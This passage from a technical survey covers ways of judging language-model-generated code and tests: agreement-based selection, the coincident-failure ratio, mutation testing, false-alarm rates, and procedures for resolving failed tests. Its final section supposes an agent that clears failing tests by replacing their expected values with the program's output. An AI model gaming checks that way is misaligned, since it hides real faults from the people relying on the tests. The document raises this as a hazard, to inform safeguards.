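| MBPP+ | 77.5 | 84.2 | 90.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1 | 88.5 | 93.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3 | 34.0 | 42.9 |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7 | 61.7 | 80.3 |

On BigCodeBench, a better selection rule could gain at most 7 points. Gaining another 18.6 points would require better tests, because correct and wrong programs passed exactly the same ones.

When a larger model from the same family, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote the tests instead, CodeT's accuracy changed by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+. In the original CodeT study, by contrast, giving code-davinci-002's tests to two weaker models from other developers, InCoder and CodeGen, raised their accuracy by 6 to 16 points. The tests those two models wrote themselves were much less accurate, so the gain probably came from better tests rather than from having a different model write them.

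### Using agreement to filter the tests

*Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) describes ConVerTest, a system that uses the same kind of agreement to decide which tests to keep. A model first writes the inputs for each test without expected values. It then completes each test several times, and the system keeps the most common version. Separately, the model writes several programs, checking and revising each one.

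The system groups the programs as CodeT does, but scores each group by multiplying the number of tests passed by the square root of the number of programs in the group, which gives large groups less weight than in CodeT. It then takes a program from the highest-scoring group as the reference and discards every test that this program fails.

Taherkhani and colleagues judged the tests by running them on the benchmarks' correct programs. The last column below is calculated from their published percentages:

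| Benchmark | Model | Correct tests before filtering | Correct tests after filtering | Wrong tests that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Gemma 3 | 51% | 90% | about 10% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Qwen3-Coder | 76% | 91% | about 29% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | GPT-5-mini | 72% | 86% | about 40% |
| Less Basic Python Problems | Gemma 3 | 53% | 84% | about 19% |
| Less Basic Python Problems | Qwen3-Coder | 73% | 88% | about 34% |
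| Less Basic Python Problems | GPT-5-mini | 77% | 84% | about 61% |

The filter removed many false alarms while keeping 89% to 96% of the correct tests, and line coverage fell by at most two points. But a wrong test survives only if the winning program passes it, so each surviving wrong test expects behaviour that the winning program has and the benchmark's correct program lacks. For GPT-5-mini on the second benchmark, more than half of the wrong tests survived. Some may reflect a reasonable reading of an unclear task. In a sample of 100 wrong tests taken before filtering, the researchers traced 12 to ambiguous or incomplete descriptions, and another 28 expected behaviour that nobody had requested.

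### When agreement selects a shared error

Agreement is a good guide only when wrong programs make different mistakes. Suppose four of the shop's five programs wrongly apply the discount only above ten items. A model writes 20 tests. All the programs pass 18 of them, and the other two are for ten items, with expected prices of $200 and $190. Each program passes 19 tests, so counting passes gives a tie. The mistaken group wins by 76 to 19 under CodeT and by 38 to 19 under ConVerTest's formula. ConVerTest would then discard the $190 test, the only one that could have exposed the fault.

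If the team counted passes, two more tests expecting $190 would break the tie in favour of the correct program. The mistake would still win under both agreement rules, by 76 to 21 and 38 to 21. If the other four programs had made four different mistakes, each would have formed its own group and the correct program would have won by passing the most tests.

In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) call this problem the "popularity trap" and find that it often affects different models together. According to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), selecting for diversity instead of consensus recovered up to 95% of the possible gain from combining models.

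A team that uses comparison as a warning can catch some shared mistakes by investigating every disagreement, even when only one program differs from the rest. If 90% of a model's programs share a mistake, a majority vote among ten will nearly always return the wrong answer. But there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is correct, and a 99.5% chance with fifty. Wang and Zhu's majority rule would usually ignore a single differing program. Counting any difference also produces more false alarms, which rose from 12 to 31 in their experiment.

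## Measuring independence and judging failed tests

A second source of tests is worth adding if it catches mistakes that the first misses and doesn't reject too much correct code. A team can measure both effects by running the tests on programs it already knows to be right or wrong.

### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem proposes the *coincident-failure ratio* as a measure of independence. It compares how a tester does on two sets of flawed programs. One set contains mistakes that the author's model really made. The flaws in the other set come from elsewhere, such as other models, people or deliberate planting. The ratio is

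miss rate on the author's own flaws ÷ miss rate on independently seeded flaws

Suppose the tester misses 33 of the author's 60 flaws (55%) and 15 of 60 seeded flaws (25%). The ratio of the miss rates is 55/25, or 2.2. A ratio of 1 means the tester misses the author's flaws as often as the seeded ones. A higher ratio suggests that the tester and the author share weaknesses, while a lower ratio suggests that the tester is especially good at catching the kinds of flaws the author makes.

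This multiple is also the ratio of actual escapes to those expected under independence in the covariance model. If the author's model puts a flaw in 10% of its programs, 5.5% of all its programs contain a flaw that the tester misses. A team that had measured the tester only on seeded flaws would have predicted 2.5%.

Ghanem suggests computing the ratio separately for each class of flaw, because a tester may be independent of an author on memory errors but correlated with it on access permissions. The team should repeat the measurement whenever either model changes. It should also keep the programs secret, since anyone who knows them could tune the tester to them.

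The ratio doesn't measure how well a tester finds flaws. A tester that misses 90% of the flaws in both sets scores 1. A tester that rejects every program misses nothing, so the collection must also include correct programs. The miss rate on seeded flaws also limits the ratio, so a tester that misses half of them can't score above 2. Any comparison should therefore report both miss rates and the false-alarm rate alongside the ratio.

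### Six things that author and tester can share

Ghanem lists six kinds of dependency that could make an author and a tester fail together:

| What they may share | Example | How to check or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both models learned from the same public code | Ask the vendors how far their data overlap |
| Ancestry | Both models descend from one base model | Look up the base model and measure the ratio |
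| Later training and vendor | One company trained both models with the same data and tests | Compare testers from several vendors, without telling them who wrote the code |
| Tools and context | Both sessions load a prompt that misstates the discount | Compare the two set-ups |
| Method of checking | Both are language models | Add a static analyser or a formal proof for the flaws it covers |
| Basis of the expected result | Both rely on the same wrong sentence in the specification | Ask the requirement's owner |

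Switching to another vendor's model leaves a faulty prompt or a wrong specification in place.

This list rests on argument, and Ghanem states that the paper reports no new experiment. The paper's evidence comes from measurements by others, including the experiments by Ron and colleagues and by Nogueira and colleagues. It also cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs in which nine models made broadly the same coding errors. Those studies compare programs with other programs, so none of them measures the ratio for an author and a separate tester.

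Ghanem therefore presents the main claims as hypotheses. One is that the ratio exceeds 1 when author and tester share these dependencies, especially for flaws in meaning rather than syntax. That hypothesis would be wrong if such pairs scored about 1 on every class of flaw. Another is that vendor names predict the ratio less well than measured overlap in data, ancestry and training. That one would be wrong if the vendor alone explained most of the variation.

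### How the ratio can mislead

If the author's flaws are harder to find than the seeded ones, the ratio exceeds 1 even for an independent tester. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), for example, twelve models judged whether hardware designs met their specifications. For 42 designs, Mahmud had both a real bug, written by a Qwen2.5-Coder model, and a planted one. In 504 reviews of each kind of bug, the models missed the real bug 28 times and the planted one 9 times, a ratio of 3.1, although none of the twelve was a Qwen model. Mahmud suggests that the real bugs were harder to find because they sat in code that the model had generated to look right, whereas a planted bug changes one visible symbol.

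A team can separate difficulty from shared weakness by giving both sets of flaws to a second model. Suppose it misses 30 of the author's 60 flaws and 15 of the 60 seeded ones. Its ratio is 2.0, so most of the first tester's 2.2 reflects how hard the author's flaws are. If the second model instead misses only 16 of the author's flaws and the same 15 seeded ones, its ratio is about 1.1, and the first tester probably shares a weakness with the author. Taking the seeded flaws from real mistakes by other models also makes the two sets more alike. Planted faults are a doubtful substitute for these mistakes, because Hamidi and colleagues found that test suites chosen for catching planted faults triggered no more model-made faults than other suites did.

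Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. With 60 flaws in each set, the 95% confidence interval around 2.2 runs from about 1.3 to 3.6. With 20 in each set and the same miss rates, it runs from 0.9 to 5.2, which includes 1. An author that makes a mistake on one task in ten needs about 600 tasks to produce 60 flaws, and dividing the flaws among four classes leaves 15 in each. Repeated mistakes shrink the effective sample further, since sixteen programs that all use the circumcircle are closer to one flaw than to sixteen.

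A strong model may make no mistakes in the code it writes for the available tasks. Sion and April ran into this problem, so they could compare testers only on planted faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had written the code, caught 221 of 230, while GPT-5.5 caught 200 under the same rules. These results don't measure how well either model would catch Claude's own mistakes.

Wrong labels can also make reviewers appear to have a blind spot when they don't. Mahmud found that six designs labelled faulty behaved correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the apparent misses in the original set of 120 designs. Most reviewers had seemed to miss 30% to 50% of one code generator's bugs, but all of those apparent misses came from three of the six designs.

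### Mutation testing

Mutation testing makes small artificial changes to a program and counts how many the tests detect, and it needs no collection of known mistakes. Each changed copy is a *mutant*. A test *kills* a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite kills, and each surviving mutant contains a change that the tests did not detect.

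Take the shop's function after somebody has corrected the comparison to `>=`, with correct tests for nine and eleven items at $20:

| Change to the program | 9 items | 10 items | 11 items | Tests for 9 and 11 | With a test for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $180 | $190 | $209 | pass | pass |
| `>= 10` becomes `>= 9` | $171 | $190 | $209 | killed | killed |
| `0.95` becomes `0.85` | $180 | $170 | $187 | killed | killed |
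| `>= 10` becomes `> 10` | $180 | $200 | $209 | survives | killed |
| `>= 10` becomes `> 9` | $180 | $190 | $209 | survives | survives |

Two tests covered every line, but mutation testing shows that a test with an order of ten is missing. The mutant in the last row is *equivalent*, meaning that it behaves exactly like the original for whole numbers of items, so no test can kill it. Someone has to identify such mutants, but they may be a minority of the survivors. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports on 65 model-written mutants that an extended set of tests had missed. Only nine were equivalent, and 49 were serious bugs in unusual cases. Other survivors exposed gaps in the task description, such as a request to merge three dictionaries without a rule for duplicate keys.

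Mutation testing treats the current program as correct, which makes it unsuitable for finding shared errors. If the shop's program still uses `>`, one of its mutants uses `>=`, which is correct. The model's wrong test, which expects $200 for ten items, kills that mutant and so raises the mutation score. The right test, which expects $190, fails on the original program, so the usual procedure excludes it.

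When the code is correct, the mutation score is somewhat informative. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* compares eleven models, two of them in two settings, on 318 Java methods with known bugs. Models whose tests had higher mutation scores tended to catch more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Among suites from a single model, the correlation was weak. The score may therefore help a team choose a model to write regression tests, but it is a poor guide for choosing among that model's suites.

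### Turning survivors into new tests

Otterson's preregistered experiments also measured how much the extra rounds of tests, which Otterson calls a critic loop, add to a single suite. The critic is the model that writes these tests, and it receives the exact change in each surviving mutant. Each new test must pass twice on the original program, and the loop stops early if two rounds in a row kill no new mutants.

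In the first experiment, the loop killed every mutant that a single suite killed, plus 105 more. But the two had started from different first suites, so some of the loop's apparent advantage could have come from starting with a better suite by chance. Five attempts by the same model on one module killed 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 mutants.

In the second experiment, which continued from fixed first suites, Claude Sonnet 5 killed an average of 78% of the remaining mutants (95% interval 59% to 94%). It killed half of them on one module, 77% and 87% on two others, and 99% on the fourth. These figures cover only four Python modules, two of them from Otterson's own projects.

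The reply limit that produced a false difference between two models passed every automated check, because a reply cut off in the middle looked like an ordinary rejected one. A critical review of the finished analysis found the problem. Earlier, a crash would have recorded every mutant as a survivor, and a wrong setting stopped the software from running newly written tests. In the first experiment, Otterson spent more on runs that these faults spoiled than on the runs that counted. One test also passed both checks on the original program and later gave a different result. A test that fails at random a third of the time will pass two checks in a row 44% of the time.

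A team comparing testers can guard against such faults by planting a mutant that any working test must kill. It can also count how many of each model's replies the software rejected, and why. The team should run the loop only after code-blind tests, because every test the critic adds has to pass on the existing program. The loop therefore protects against future changes but can't expose a misreading already in the program.

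### What to do when a test fails

A failed test shows only that the program and the test disagree. Either may be wrong, or the specification may not settle the matter. The following procedure tells these cases apart:

1. Run the test again and confirm that it ran properly. A missing argument or a server that is down says nothing about the program.
2. Find the smallest input that still fails, and record what the program returned and what the test expected.
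3. Give the input and the specification to someone who has seen neither value, and ask for the correct output and the sentence that supports it.
4. If the answer matches the test, correct the program. If it matches the program, correct the test. If no sentence decides the matter, ask the requirement's owner.
5. Run the whole suite again and save the decision with the sentence that supports it.

If a model does the third step, it should give its reasoning before its verdict. When Mahmud's reviewers gave the verdict first, fifteen of their explanations contradicted it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly because the model rejected fewer correct designs.

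A test's history also helps in judging its failure. If a test has passed for months and fails after a change, the change is a likely cause. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that a test written for one particular change has no such record and may be the only evidence available, so a false alarm from it causes more trouble.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a quick way to ask people about such failures. The system writes tests that pass on the old version of a program and fail on a proposed change. Engineers were sent a short description of how the program's behaviour had changed and asked whether they had intended it, so they didn't have to read the test. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. Of 41 alarms that reached engineers, eight (19.5%) were real faults,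 and four of those would have caused serious failures.

The 41 alarms had already been filtered. After studying 600 failures, the researchers wrote rules for recognising likely false alarms, such as a broken test runner or a test that requires a method to be called a certain number of times. These rules, together with models that rated each failure, cut human review by about 70%. Without this filtering, the share of real faults among the alarms would presumably have been lower.

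### Why most alarms can be false

Even a useful suite can raise mostly false alarms if most programs are correct. Suppose a team tests 1,000 programs, of which 100 are faulty. Its suite flags half of the faulty programs and a fifth of the correct ones. That gives 50 true alarms and 180 false ones, so only 22% of the flagged programs are faulty. The suite is still informative, because 6.5% of the programs that pass are faulty, compared with 10% of all programs.

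Current agents come close to these rates. In *TestPrism*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran agents' tests on five correct and five wrong programs for each of 300 tasks. The best agent overall, running Claude Fable 5.1, wrote test suites that rejected 79% of the wrong programs and 27% of the correct ones, not counting the reference solution. At this agent's rates, the team's 1,000 programs would produce 79 true alarms and 246 false ones. Half of the failures that Li and colleagues analysed came from faulty checks, and most of the rest came from behaviour that the tests never covered.

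A team that estimates its false-alarm rate from one correct program per task will underestimate it. The same agent's test suites succeeded on 60% of the tasks when checked against the reference solution alone, but on only 28% when they also had to classify the other nine programs correctly.

Even a small share of wrong tests can make a large suite reject a correct program. If each test has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a suite of 50 has a 39% chance of containing at least one wrong test. In Sion and April's study, only 0.7% of the tests from the combined procedure failed on the reference program, but those suites still rejected a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even after the researchers corrected their test runner. If any failed test blocks release, someone therefore has to determine whether the test or the program is wrong.

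### What a second source of tests adds

Suppose the team adds a second suite with the same rates as the first. The effect depends on how far the two suites overlap and on whether the team investigates a program when either suite flags it or only when both do:

| Second suite | Investigate if flagged by | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Faulty programs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
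| None | – | 50 | 180 | 22% | 50 |
| Independent | either | 75 | 324 | 19% | 25 |
| Independent | both | 25 | 36 | 41% | 75 |
| Shares 80% of the first suite's alarms | either | 60 | 216 | 22% | 40 |
| Shares 80% of the first suite's alarms | both | 40 | 144 | 22% | 60 |

A second, independent suite can halve the number of missed faults but adds 144 false alarms. The team can use agreement between the two suites to decide which alarms to check first. It can start with the 61 programs that both suites flagged, where 41% of the alarms are true, and then check the 338 that only one flagged, where 15% are.

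When the suites overlap heavily, their agreement adds no evidence, and the second suite finds only ten more faults. Asking one model repeatedly is an extreme case of this overlap. Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts each on every design. Each model's five verdicts all agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs, and a majority vote did not improve accuracy.

The overlap between models can differ for true and false alarms, so the team should measure each separately. Two models may find different faults and still raise the same false alarm because both filled a gap in the specification with the same unsupported guess. Such guesses could be one reason why test suites from all four models in Cuadron and Gupta's study often rejected the developers' correct code.

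Improving the specification may help more than adding a suite. If clearer rules cut the first suite's false alarms from 20% to 5% of correct programs, the team would have 50 true alarms and 45 false ones.

### Who may change the test

The quickest way to clear a failed test is to replace its expected value with whatever the program returned. In the example, an agent that always did this would make the right change for the 78% of alarms that are false, but it would also erase all 50 detections of real faults. In the shop, changing the expected value from $190 to $200 would make the test compare the code with its own output instead of with the specification.

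The person or model that wrote the code should therefore not be able to change a test alone. Any change needs approval from someone else and a sentence from the specification that supports the new expected value. Changing a correct program to satisfy a wrong test is just as harmful, so Sion and April let the builder contest a failure. Their builders received reports from many invalid tests, yet no correct program became faulty. They also forbid the tester to repair the code, since that would make it a second builder.

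People only have to rule on failures that the specification can't settle. Suppose a customer orders twelve items at $20 and returns three. The remaining nine cost $171 if the discount stands and $180 if it lapses, and the shop's sentence supports either figure. More tests or models can't resolve this, because the answer depends on what the shop's owner wants. The owner must also decide when two rules conflict, or when the specification clearly requires a result that looks wrong for the customer. The audit of X-PBT's failures traced about a quarter of them to bugs in reference solutions, so a reference program can't take the owner's place.

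The owner should see the order and the two possible totals before seeing a model's verdict on which is correct. Ghanem expects people who see a machine's verdict first to become less independent of it, though so far the evidence is indirect. The owner's decision then goes into the specification as a new rule, and the order for twelve items with three returned becomes a test.
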